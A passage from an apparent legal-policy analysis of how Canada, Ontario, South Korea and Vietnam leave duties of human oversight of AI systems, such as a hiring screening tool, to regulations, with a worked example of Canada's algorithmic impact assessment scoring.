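The screening tool was in the first class. The cabinet could still add, change or delete classes by regulation, but it first had to consider the severity of the possible harm, who would suffer it and whether another law already dealt with the problem. Canada's law on transporting dangerous goods uses a schedule in the same way. Companies would have known on the day the bill passed which uses it covered, and the government would have kept the flexibility it asked for in 2022.

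The amendments finally put a duty of human oversight in the bill, but left the details to regulations. They divided the duty between the two companies. Before putting a high-impact system on the market, the vendor had to include "the features prescribed by regulation that permit human oversight of its operation". The hiring company had to "ensure that humans are, in accordance with the regulations, overseeing the system's operations".

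The vendor's duty required nothing until the cabinet prescribed features for it to include. The wording of the hiring company's duty could mean either that the company needed someone overseeing the tool from the day the section took effect, or that it owed nothing until there were regulations to follow. A breach carried the same maximum fine as in the original bill.

In the paragraph just before the one on oversight features, the drafters required the vendor to test whether its measures against harm and bias worked, without making that duty depend on regulations. They could have done the same for oversight. They could also have put a few minimum requirements in a schedule, such as the power to reverse a ranking and training in when to do so, and let the cabinet amend them as it could amend the seven classes. The minister said the details had to vary with the risk and develop with the technology,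 but a schedule would have allowed for that too.

Even on the more generous reading, the company's duty was weak compared with Article 26 of the AI Act. It did not require the overseers to have competence, authority or enough time. A separate section required the company to describe its staff's roles and training in a written accountability framework, but the content of that framework also depended on regulations. The duty was to oversee the system's operations, so a recruiter watching a dashboard might have met it.

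The duty to stop using a faulty system was also narrower than the EU's. The hiring company had to investigate if it had reason to suspect that the tool had caused serious harm or that the tool's safeguards would not prevent such harm. If the suspicion was correct, the company had to shut the tool down until it had fixed the problem. The minister's examples of serious harm were death and bodily harm, so a pattern of discriminatory rankings might not have qualified. In the EU, a risk to fundamental rights is enough to trigger the duty under Article 26(5).

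The government made some concessions on the commissioner's independence, but most of the original complaint still applied. The commissioner would have had the power to order companies to hand over documents and to carry out audits, and could have entered business premises and tested systems. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing. But the commissioner would still have worked inside the minister's department, and only the minister could have ordered a company to fix or withdraw a system. If the minister did not designate a commissioner, the minister would also have exercised the commissioner's powers.

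### The end of AIDA

Champagne warned the committee that without the bill, many AI systems would remain unregulated in Canada for many more years. Thirteen months later, on 6 January 2025, the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills, including C-27.

The missing rules don't fully explain the bill's failure, since it also contained a contentious overhaul of privacy law and the date of prorogation had nothing to do with AI. Still, Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) says that both AIDA and the decision to tie privacy reform to it drew wide criticism and slowed the bill. Leaving the content for later was supposed to spare Parliament an argument about details, but the committee asked for the details anyway, and the government had to supply many of them when the bill was halfway through the Commons. If the bill had included the seven classes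 from the start, it would have had a year and a half longer to pass.

The government tried again on 15 June 2026 with Bill C-36, which would enact a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. In its announcement, the Government of Canada (2026) pointed out that the existing privacy law was more than 25 years old and predated algorithmic decision-making. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that the new bill contains no equivalent of AIDA. It has no class of high-impact systems and no duty to oversee them. Fasken describes the national AI strategy published earlier that month as conspicuously silent on AI legislation.

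C-36 does give rights to people affected by automated decisions. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, section 63 covers any system that makes a prediction, recommendation or decision about someone that could have "a legal or similarly significant effect". The term "automated decision system" includes simple rules and regression analysis as well as machine learning, so a vendor could not avoid the section by using an older technique. Because recommendations count, the hiring company would still be covered if a recruiter made the final decision.

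If the affected person asks, the organisation must explain what kinds of personal information the system used, where the information came from and which factors mattered most. The person may also make written representations to an employee who can review the decision. C-27's privacy provisions had offered only the explanation, and Fasken compares the added right to make representations to Québec's privacy law. According to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*, organisations would also have to describe their automated systems in general terms in their public privacy policies.

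These rights are in the bill itself, though it leaves other matters, such as the details of transferring data abroad, to regulations. They will still take time to come into effect, because the commission that would enforce them does not exist and its creation depends on a separate online harms bill, C-34. The commission would take over private-sector privacy from the independent Privacy Commissioner, and the cabinet would appoint its members, so the argument about independence may well start again. The Parliament of Canada's record showed no second-reading activity by late July. C-36 was still pending when Rijo (2026) reported on it in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* on 19 September, two days before the Commons was due to sit again.

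Many job applicants would get nothing from Bill C-36. According to Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026), the bill expressly covers applicants' information only if they apply to a federal work, undertaking or business. That category includes banks, airlines and telephone companies, but not most employers. The bill also covers information that an organisation uses in commercial activities, and an applicant to a furniture shop could argue that hiring is one. That argument looks weak, because it would make the separate clause on applicants largely redundant.

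### Ontario's conditional duty

AIDA would not have applied to federal government institutions, which have their own Directive on Automated Decision-Making. Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* covers only public sector bodies, such as provincial ministries, municipalities, school boards and children's aid societies. It applies whether the body developed an AI system, bought one or used a publicly available one, but it places no duties on the vendor.

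Section 5 sets general duties for a public body, which must inform the public about its use of AI, adopt an accountability framework, take steps to manage risk, follow any further requirements and avoid prohibited uses. Section 6 deals with specific uses, and paragraph 6(2)(b) requires the body to ensure that an individual "exercises oversight of the use" of the system. That individual must also provide additional information about the use.

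The oversight duty in section 6 of Ontario's law depends on regulations in three ways. It applies only to public bodies that the regulations name or describe, only when they use AI in circumstances that the regulations specify, and only in the manner that the regulations set out. Under the amended AIDA, an applicant could at least have argued that some oversight was due from the start. That argument isn't available in Ontario, because section 6 covers no public body without regulations. In effect, the section is an enabling clause. Most of section 5 works the same way. It requires a body to take "such steps as may be prescribed" to manage risk, so a body has no such steps to take until the cabinet prescribes them.

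Section 7 provides that the provincial cabinet "may" make these regulations, but it sets no deadline and gives little idea of what they should contain. It lists the subjects that regulations on informing the public can cover, from the content and timing of a notice to exemptions. It mentions staff roles and the documentation of a system's performance for accountability frameworks. For oversight, it only authorises regulations "governing the exercise of oversight". Nothing in the Act requires the overseer to be competent, to understand the system or to have the power to overrule it. Section 8 lets the minister set technical standards for AI, but these also have to be made by regulation.

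The Act lets the minister issue binding directives on cyber security, and on digital technology for children in schools and children's aid societies, without going through the usual procedure for regulations. Directives are quicker to make than regulations, but the AI sections don't provide for them. If the case for leaving the rules out of the statute is that AI changes quickly, it is odd to omit the fastest way of making them.

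The office of Ontario's privacy commissioner called the Act an "empty shell". The regulations the province made under it in July 2026 dealt with cyber security and children's data. They did not specify which public bodies or uses of AI section 6 covers, so the section would apply to none even if the province brought the AI sections into force.

Ontario's caution has some merit. A small school board that uses a chatbot to answer questions about bus routes does not need the same arrangements as a children's aid society that uses AI to help decide which families to visit. The cabinet can start with the most dangerous uses and the bodies best able to cope, and it can control much of what its own ministries do without a statute. But the legislature could have kept that flexibility and still protected people in the meantime by applying section 6 to every public body that uses AI to help make decisions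 about individuals, and letting the cabinet exempt those that did not need it. The protection would then have applied unless the cabinet removed it, whereas under the current Act it does not apply until the cabinet acts.

### The screening tool in Canada and Ontario

The table shows how each text applies to the company that uses the tool or, for Ontario, to a city that uses it to fill municipal jobs, assuming the relevant provisions are in force.

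| Legal text | With no regulations | With regulations on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA as tabled, 2022 | Nothing, because no system counts as high-impact | Oversight of the tool, if the cabinet covers recruitment and chooses oversight as a measure |
| AIDA as amended, 2023 | Arguably, some person overseeing the tool | Oversight in whatever form the cabinet sets |
| Bill C-36, 2026 | An explanation on request, and an employee who can review the decision, if the employer is federally regulated | No change, because the bill has no oversight duty |
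| Ontario's Act, 2024 | Nothing | Oversight by an individual, if the cabinet covers the city and this use of AI |

Suppose someone applies for jobs at a bank, a furniture chain and a city in Ontario, and the same tool rejects all three applications. If C-36 becomes law, the applicant could ask the bank why and write to an employee who can review the decision. The furniture chain probably wouldn't have to respond to such requests. Discrimination law applies to all three employers, but applicants have to suspect discrimination before they can use it, and a rejection letter may give them no reason to.

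Of the three, only the city might one day have to put someone in charge of overseeing the tool. If the cabinet made the necessary regulations and the city ignored them, letting the tool reject people without human oversight, the city would face no fine under the Act. Under section 12, the Act creates no private law duty of care, which would make it hard for the applicant to sue the city for negligence based on the breach. Under section 13, a failure to comply does not affect the validity of any decision, so the rejection would stand.

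## What happens when the statute names the duty and the government defines it?

South Korea's National Assembly wrote a duty of human oversight into the AI Framework Act and left the details to the government. Unlike the duties in the Canadian and Ontarian texts, this one has been in force since 22 January 2026, so there is already evidence of how a government defines such a duty. The science ministry kept the duty but made rules that narrowed which companies and systems it covers. Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, also leaves much to the government, including the list of high-risk systems.

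### One line in the Korean Act

Article 34(1) lists six measures that a company must take when it provides high-impact AI, or a product or service that uses it. The fourth, in full and in Park's literal translation, is "To assign human management and oversight of high-impact AI". The others are a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, a plan for protecting users, records of these measures, and anything further that the national AI committee decides.

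The EU's AI Act requires the overseer to be competent and to have the power to reverse a ranking. The item requires neither, but like Article 14 of the Act, it stops a company from relying only on a statistical test for bias.

Companies must take the six measures "in accordance with Presidential Decree", which the government issued the day before the Act took effect. Oddly, Article 34(2) requires the minister to publish the details of each measure but provides only that the minister "may recommend" that companies comply with them, so the Assembly did not oblige anyone to follow the details.

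The Assembly was firmer about which fields count as high-impact. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists ten fields in the definition. One is judgments or evaluations that significantly affect an individual's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". An eleventh entry lets the government add fields by decree, but no entry lets it remove any.

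An agency under the ministry drafted the original bill and later wrote the guideline on which systems are high-impact, so officials were not simply undoing a policy that legislators had settled. Park describes speed as the ministry's overriding aim. After nineteen competing bills had become one, the chair of the Assembly's legislation committee argued for passing it first and amending it later. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024. *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* (이, 2026) reports that 260 of the 264 members present voted in favour.

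### From the decree down to the guidelines

*South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, by the law firm Baker Botts, covers the drafts the ministry released in September 2025. It describes four layers: the Act, the decree, notices and guidelines. The table shows what each contributes to the oversight duty.

| Layer | Must companies follow it? | What it adds on oversight |
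|---|---|---|
| Article 34(1) of the Act | Yes | Someone must manage and oversee the system |
| Enforcement Decree, January 2026 | Yes | Publication of the overseer's name and contact details, records kept for five years, and exemptions for some sectors |
| Ministerial notice, as drafted in September 2025 | The minister may only recommend it | When and how people can intervene, means of interrupting the system and rolling it back, inspections, and training |
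| Guidelines, January 2026 | No | A checklist for companies, and the ministry's view of which systems and companies the Act covers |

The duty to publish a name is the decree's most concrete addition, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU's AI Act has an equivalent. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the company must post the details on its website or at its premises. It must also post the main points of its risk management and explanation plans and its measures for protecting users, though it can leave out trade secrets. To post a name, a company has to choose someone, and a journalist or regulator then knows whom to call. But they can't tell from the name alone whether that person understands the tool or could stop it.

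The more useful material is in guidance that companies may ignore, including four items on oversight in the guideline on companies' duties. While developing the system, the company should set standards for when people get involved and decide how they can step in. Once the system is running, the company should inspect it regularly and train the people responsible. A vendor that did all this for its screening tool would have a reasonable oversight programme. But if it only appointed someone and posted their name, the ministry would have to argue, with little help from the statute's text, that this person was not really overseeing anything.

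Park objects that the checklist treats every high-impact system alike, both in the kind of oversight it requires and in who must provide it. For systems that affect people's rights, he thinks the duty is better read as requiring a human in the loop, and that it should fall on the deployer, who makes the final decision. For systems that affect physical safety, he prefers a human on the loop who can act in an emergency, and would give that duty to developers.

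### When a recruiter takes the tool out of the law

The Act covers evaluations that significantly affect someone's rights, and it gives employment as an example. On an ordinary reading, that includes a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter. The ministry's guideline is much narrower. According to Park's summary, its high-impact class covers only "fully automated hiring".

If a recruiter has to confirm each rejection, the tool will generally fall outside the class, and nobody owes any of the duties in Article 34. The Korean duty to assign human oversight therefore applies mainly to hiring tools that have no human in the loop. This makes some sense, because a fully automated tool's mistakes go straight to the applicant. But a tool can fall outside the class even if the recruiter clicks "approve" four hundred times in an afternoon, which gives companies a reason to add such a recruiter.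 The European Commission takes nearly the opposite position on whether a recruiter's confirmation exempts a tool.

The Act names loans and employment together, but the guideline treats them differently for no obvious reason. It includes certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects, apparently even if they are not fully automated.

The ministry acknowledged that few existing uses met the definition apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive without a person ready to take over, and it described the rules as aimed at future risks. Yet the decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the duties if they comply with their own sector's laws, as it does digital medical products, nuclear power facilities and self-navigating ships. These exemptions are easier to defend than the narrowing of the definition, because another law already applies. But together they left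 very few systems subject to all of the Act's high-impact duties when the duties took effect.

A company can't rely completely on the guideline, because it does not bind the courts. Under Article 33, the company must assess whether its own system is high-impact, and it can ask the minister to confirm. Baker Botts notes that courts would make the final decision in a dispute, and a judge who started with the statute might well conclude that a ranking is an "evaluation" even if a recruiter looks at it afterwards.

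Practising lawyers still seem unsure. At a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, said that having a human make the final decision does not make classification easy (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). If staff consult an AI system's score for an applicant, someone has to work out how much the score influenced the result, and Kang wanted clearer criteria for that. Kang also said it was unclear how the Act treats personnel decisions other than hiring. Companies were making the same general complaint in July, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

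### The hiring company becomes the protected party

The ministry's other big change was to who has to comply. The Act divides "AI business operators" into development operators, which develop and provide AI, and use operators, which use AI supplied by a development operator to provide products or services. A "user" receives an AI product or service and has no duties.

Lawyers had generally taken "use operator" to mean what the EU calls a deployer, which would have included the hiring company. In its guideline, the ministry instead emphasizes the word "provides". The hiring company buys a tool and uses it for its own purposes without providing AI to anyone, so on the ministry's reading it is a user.

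Park illustrates the consequences with four parties. Company A develops a hiring tool, B resells it, C uses it to recruit, and D applies to C for a job. Under the ministry's interpretation, A is both a development operator and a use operator, and B is a use operator. Both owe the duties, and C is the user they must protect. D is neither an operator nor a user, so A and B do not owe the duties to D. The EU's AI Act would give C duties and protect D.

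Now suppose C lets the tool send out rejections by itself, so that even the ministry's guideline treats it as high-impact. A and B must assign people to oversee it and publish their names. A can at least build a switch that stops the tool, but B may be a startup that only passes the software on. Park argues it is unreasonable to impose duties on such companies for the benefit of customers who often have more power than they do. C alone decides whom to reject, yet the Act does not require C to assign anyone to oversee the tool.

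D could in theory find A's website and call the person named there, but that person has no authority to withdraw C's rejection. D would also have to know that A was involved. The Act requires advance notice of high-impact AI to be given to users, but the user here is C, which already knows what it bought, rather than D.

The guideline also says operators should try to compensate users after an incident. If the tool malfunctioned and rejected hundreds of good candidates, any compensation under the guideline would go to the company that had used it. Park considers this excessive, since the company can protect itself through its contract with the vendor.

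The ministry is only partly responsible, because the Assembly itself wrote "user" into the provisions on notice and protection plans. The one provision that covers people in general is the assessment of a system's impact on fundamental rights, and operators only have to "endeavor" to carry that out. The oversight item doesn't name a beneficiary, so it could have protected D, the applicant, if it had applied to C, the company that makes the decision. D lost that protection mainly because the ministry moved the duty away from C.

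The guideline softens the result a little. When a system affects someone other than its user, it recommends that operators consider that person when they design their protection policy. Park points out that the statute gives no basis for this recommendation, which isn't binding anyway.

### Building the tool instead of buying it

If C buys its tool, A and B at least have duties. If C builds the tool itself, it may be that nobody does.

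Kang raised this problem with the example of a bank that develops its own AI system for reviewing loan applications. Because the bank uses the system only internally and provides its customers with loans, it could argue that it does not provide AI and is therefore neither kind of operator. It might then conclude that it need not tell applicants about the system, and people who don't know that AI was involved are unlikely to contest what it did. Kang claimed only that the law should be clear enough to prevent this argument, not that the bank would win it. An employer with an in-house screening tool could make the same argument.

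Shin & Kim had given a less reassuring answer for such a bank in February. In its example, a company that develops generative AI and provides loan screening services is at once a development operator, a use operator and a provider of high-impact AI. The two accounts are compatible only if "providing loan screening services" means screening for other lenders, and a bank would want to confirm that meaning before deciding whether to appoint an overseer.

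Park thinks the ministry has misread the Act. The term "use operator" naturally suggests a company that uses AI, and the Assembly modelled the law on the EU's, which gives deployers duties. If a court agreed with him, it would mean that hiring companies had owed an oversight duty since January 2026. So under the ministry's reading, these companies have avoided the cost of compliance but still face legal uncertainty.

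### Orders, fines and the grace period

The Act caps administrative fines at a flat 30 million won, about US$20,000. The EU's cap for an oversight failure is several hundred times higher.

Under the Act, a company that fails to assign an overseer can be fined only after the ministry has found the breach and ordered the company to correct it, and the company has disobeyed. But a company that fails to notify users of high-impact AI in advance, for example in its terms of service, risks a fine straight away, according to Shin & Kim.

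For a large company, an order from the ministry may matter more than the fine. The Act allows the ministry to order a suspension as well as a correction, and a vendor that had to suspend its main product could lose far more than 30 million won. But the ministry has to investigate before it can order anything, and for now it mostly doesn't investigate.

When the Act took effect, the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, lasting until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. It said it would investigate only in exceptional cases, which Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* lists as deaths, human rights violations and national damage. Systematic discrimination against women by a screening tool could arguably qualify as a human rights violation, but someone would have to discover it first,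 and routine investigations are one way to do that.

In April 2025 Hwang Jeong-a, one of the few former scientists on the Assembly committee responsible for the Act, proposed delaying it by three years, but the committee did not support her. The ministry then introduced a shorter grace period on its own authority. Unlike a postponement, the grace period leaves the duties in force, so a company that ignores them is in breach, though a company with limited money for compliance may not see much difference.

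### Why the ministry narrowed the Act

The ministry (MSIT) said its principle was "minimum necessary regulation". It worried about overlap with existing laws and about the burden on industry as a whole, because almost any company might use AI internally, so a duty on deployers would have reached well beyond the technology sector. When it announced the draft decree in November 2025, it also said it would use the grace period to help companies meet their obligations. The government also wants South Korea to be among the world's top three AI powers, and by 2025 other governments were retreating from strict AI rules.

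The concern about burden is fair, but the Act already dealt with much of it by applying the oversight duty only to companies using AI in the listed fields. Removing deployers altogether was a blunt way to reduce the remaining burden. The ministry could instead have exempted small employers, or given deployers one light duty, such as naming a recruiter with the power to reverse a rejection.

Park also has a less flattering explanation, which is that the part of the ministry that handles AI descends from the agency that regulated telecoms, where protecting "users" from a powerful network operator makes sense. An AI vendor rarely has such power over a hospital or a large employer. He also accuses the ministry of choosing a law that covers every sector partly to extend its own authority. Park is not a neutral observer, since he advised against the EU model in 2021 and belongs to the presidential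 council that later demanded changes, but the hiring example shows the mismatch he describes, whatever the motive.

### Criticism from every side

Civil society opposition came mainly from the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers. They wanted a law closer to the EU's, with bans on some uses of AI. When the ministry published its draft rules, they demanded protection for the people affected by AI, and when the Act took effect, they accused the government of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights.

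The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, took a similar position. In September 2025 it advised against postponing the regulatory provisions, and in December it recommended strengthening the draft decree to protect human dignity and other rights. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that the draft made the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic" by delaying its consequences and minimising its reach.

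Business groups thought the rules were still too heavy. A headline in the newspaper Hankyung, reproduced in Lee's *S. Korea* (2025), summed up the dispute over the draft decree as "effectively unregulated" against "detrimental to competitiveness". *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, an American think tank that favours light regulation, objected to broad definitions and to requiring reporting procedures rather than oversight based on how systems perform. Korean startups said they were poorly prepared and the burden on them was excessive.

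Some industry groups, though, agreed with the activists about roles. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked the ministry to separate the duties of those who build AI systems from the duties of those who put them into services for customers. It also wanted "user" to mean the person who ultimately receives the product or service, not a business that builds AI into its own offering. BSA, which represents Microsoft and OpenAI among others, likewise asked for a clear split between developers and deployers. Both groups were presumably acting out of self-interest, since their members would rather not answer for what customers do with their products. But a rule that made hiring companies responsible for their own rejections would benefit applicants as well as vendors.

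### Attempts to repair the Act

The presidential council on AI strategy, which the Act gives a statutory basis, published the final version of its action plan in February 2026. In item 34, the council criticises the Act's regulatory provisions and the rules made under them for lacking "clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". It instructs the ministry to amend the Act to protect affected persons instead of users, and to allocate duties properly among developers, distributors and deployers. The amendment would reverse the most important effect of the ministry's rulemaking.

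Only one set of amendments passed since the original Act has dealt with AI policy in substance. The Assembly approved it in December 2025, and its main changes concerned other matters, namely the council's structure, support for AI specialists and the use of AI in the public sector. The last parts took effect on 21 July 2026.

The amended Act recognises groups who have difficulty using AI, and Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that the government's draft decree counted jobseekers and women with career breaks among them. Assessments of a system's impact on fundamental rights have to take these groups into account. If the vendor chose to do such an assessment of the screening tool, it would therefore have to consider the women with career breaks whom the tool marks down.

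More ambitious proposals are pending. Members of the Assembly introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One, from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and colleagues, would extend the high-impact class to AI that significantly affects where employees work, what tasks they get and how their employer manages them. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. In September, Cha Ji-ho of the ruling Democratic Party and others proposed a separate law that would let people demand an explanation or re-examination of an AI system's judgment, according to 김 (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화*.

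The ministry has been preparing its own reform since March, with a group of about fifty people from academia, industry and civil society. A smaller team began turning the group's ideas into legal text in September, and the ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of 2026. The team was reportedly considering alternative versions of articles on which members disagreed sharply.

The reform might not give the hiring company an oversight duty. Park wants deployers to carry out impact assessments and tell people when they use AI, but he would remove most duties that apply while a system is in use, including real-time human oversight, and leave them to the laws of each sector. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a human in the loop is the right model for decisions about people's rights and that the deployer should provide it. He would presumably answer that employment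 law should impose the duty, but that would protect the applicant only if legislators amend it.

### Vietnam's law, decree and list

Vietnam's National Assembly passed its AI law, Law 134/2025/QH15, on 10 December 2025. As Park records, the law replaced the AI provisions of a Digital Technology Industry Act that the Assembly had passed that June. Those provisions took effect on 1 January 2026 and lasted two months. Vietnam's legislators could evidently change a statute quickly when they wanted to.

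The law contains provisions on human oversight, and the government has since issued Decree 142/2026 to implement the law. Decision 33/2026 lists 46 high-risk systems and sets transition dates.

The most important difference from South Korea is that Vietnam's list is in a subordinate rule rather than the statute. The Korean Assembly put the fields, including employment, into the statute, so the ministry could not formally remove hiring from the law. It could only publish a non-binding guideline that interpreted hiring very narrowly, and a court can reject that interpretation. In Vietnam, a company has to check the government's list to find out whether its screening tool is high-risk. The government can shorten that list openly and with binding effect, which leaves an applicant's lawyer with fewer grounds for a challenge. A vendor might still reasonably prefer the Vietnamese approach, because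 an official list of 46 systems should be easier to apply than ten broad fields and a disputed guideline.

Transition dates can also narrow a duty temporarily, normally by postponing it. South Korea's grace period instead left the duty in force and suspended most of the enforcement, so a company without an overseer is already breaking the law. The two approaches may have the same effect on when a company decides to train its recruiters, but only the Korean one lets a court or business partner treat the company as in breach in the meantime.

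### What the statute secured

Because South Korea's Act names the duty, providers of high-impact AI have had to assign a human overseer since the day it took effect, whereas Ontario's public bodies still have no such obligation. The ministry also could not abolish the duty by decree. When it narrowed the Act through guidelines, critics could compare them with the statute and show where they differed, and Park's legal argument depends on that comparison. Nobody could have made such a comparison with Canada's original bill, because it had no oversight provision.

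The ministry could still change nearly everything that determined whether the duty would help a rejected applicant. The Assembly had named the task and the field, but it had not clearly said that a company using AI to make decisions about people was an operator, or that a system remained high-impact when a person approved its output. Two sentences in the definitions would have settled both points and still left the ministry to decide by decree how often to inspect the system, how to train the overseer and where to post their name.

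## How precise can later rules on human oversight be?

Those who would leave oversight to later rules argue that officials can write more detailed rules than a legislature because they know the systems better. South Korea's guidelines are detailed, but companies don't have to follow them, and Ontario's cabinet has not used its powers. Three binding instruments written by officials are a better test of the argument: the Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the US memorandum M-25-21, which bind only government bodies, and California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, which bind private businesses.

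### Canada's directive and its four levels

The Treasury Board, a committee of the Canadian cabinet, issued the directive under the Financial Administration Act, and it took effect in April 2019. It applies when a federal department uses an automated system to make an administrative decision about someone, or to help an official make one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the example of a tool that screens résumés and picks candidates for interview. The directive would still apply if an official made the final decision, whereas South Korea's guideline generally would not count the tool as high-impact in that case.

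The Canadian and EU rules both exempt older systems until someone changes them significantly. The EU's AI Act leaves open what that means, but the Canadian guide explains it. Using the system on a different group of people counts as a significant change. Retraining the model doesn't, unless it significantly affects what the system can do. A department could still argue about "significantly", but it has more guidance than a vendor in the EU.

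Before a department puts a system into use, it has to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, this questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about the measures taken to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, which means 62 or more, can deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score as a percentage of 169 determines the level:

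| Level | Expected impact | Percentage of maximum score | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% | No |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% | No |
| III | High | 51–75% | Yes |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% | Yes |

### Scoring a benefits decision

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give 30 risk points to a machine-learning system for Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit. They place it at Level I, at the lower end of the scale, where it can make decisions without direct human involvement. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, but 30 points would be about 18% of today's maximum.

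Another Government of Canada assessment shows how individual answers contribute to a system's score. It covers a related system that decides whether to recalculate benefits on old claims. The system got three points for replacing a decision that a person would otherwise make, but none for replacing judgement or discretion, which the department said it did not do. It got one point because its effects were reversible and another because they were likely to be brief. The department explained that the system made a single decision about each claim and that the claims were no longer active.

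Suppose a department builds a tool that decides whether applicants qualify for a disability benefit. The scores below are invented, but the maximums are current.

| Risk area | Maximum | Disability benefit tool |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 11 |
| System | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 52 | 31 |
| Data | 55 | 30 |
| **Total** | **169** | **96** |

If the department has 50 mitigation points, it gets no deduction. Its score is 96 out of 169, or 57%, which puts the tool at Level III, so an official has to make the final decision on each application.

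If the department then consults more widely, improves its privacy safeguards and documents its data checks, it might earn another 12 mitigation points, for a total of 62. The 15% deduction then lowers the tool's score to 81.6, or 48%, which puts it at Level II, where it can refuse a disability benefit without an official deciding the case. The extra measures may be worthwhile, but they don't necessarily make a wrong refusal less serious for the applicant. The rule that a person must make the decision can therefore stop applying because of improvements that have little to do with human judgement.

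The weights are also a problem, because questions about data are worth more than questions about the system's impact on people. A system with the maximum score in both the impact and decision areas would have 60 points, or 36%, and would need just over 26 more points from the other areas to reach Level III. Most systems with such serious effects would probably get those points, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

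The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, it means that a department that knows little about a vendor's model could end up at a lower level than one that has investigated it.

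Departments score themselves, although outside experts review systems at Level II and above. The scoring rules are much more detailed than anything in the AI Act, but the precise scores depend on an official's answers and on the choice of weights. Critics can at least check the published record. In February 2026, for instance, Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) covered a tool that summarises claims for disability benefits.

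### What the official has to do

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is much less detailed about oversight itself. At Levels III and IV, the 2023 text requires that the process have specific points at which people intervene and that a person make the final decision.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed amendments that went further. At the upper levels, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and could override them. At the lower levels, the system could still decide by itself, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override it. Departments would record every override and use the records to find and correct problems. If a system at Level II or above refused someone a benefit, the department would also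 have to tell that person how officials had used the system's output.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger testing, monitoring and accountability for senior officials among the main changes. But in *Directive*, an article on the legal status of such instruments, Mabkhout (2026) criticises the 2025 version for not addressing automation bias, even at the upper levels, where a person has to make the final decision.

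It is also unclear what "final decision" means when a tool draws up a shortlist. If the résumé tool scored at Level III, a department might think it had complied because an official chose whom to hire from the shortlist. An applicant the tool had screened out could reply that the screening was itself a final decision. The guide gives that reading some support, because it treats a decision at any point in the process as within the directive's scope.

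### Enforcement inside the government

About 97 federal institutions must follow the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because its own statute excludes it from this kind of Treasury Board control. The directive excludes national security systems, though the guide encourages departments to comply as far as they can. A department that can't meet a requirement may ask an internal architecture review board for an exception.

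The Treasury Board can put real pressure on departments because it approves their funding. But Mabkhout explains that the sanctions are internal and that, in practice, probably only the senior official in charge of the programme would be held responsible, if anyone were. If a department breaches the directive, the directive offers no remedy to a person refused a benefit, though that person can still challenge the refusal in court on ordinary grounds, such as discrimination or unreasonableness. In its 2024 amendments, the government proposed deleting the 2023 text's short section on the consequences of non-compliance.

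Compliance looks patchy. By early 2026, departments had published 32 impact assessments, while the government's AI register listed more than 400 systems from 42 institutions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the register includes research projects, systems still in development and systems that make no decisions about people. Even so, Mabkhout takes the gap as a sign that the directive has had a fairly limited effect, and suggests that its soft-law status has contributed to the slow pace. According to Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a guide from a company that sells digital services to governments, departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring systems that predate the 2025 amendments into compliance, so more assessments may have been published since.

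### The US memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. Congress had told OMB in the AI in Government Act of 2020 to give agencies guidance on AI, but left the content to OMB.

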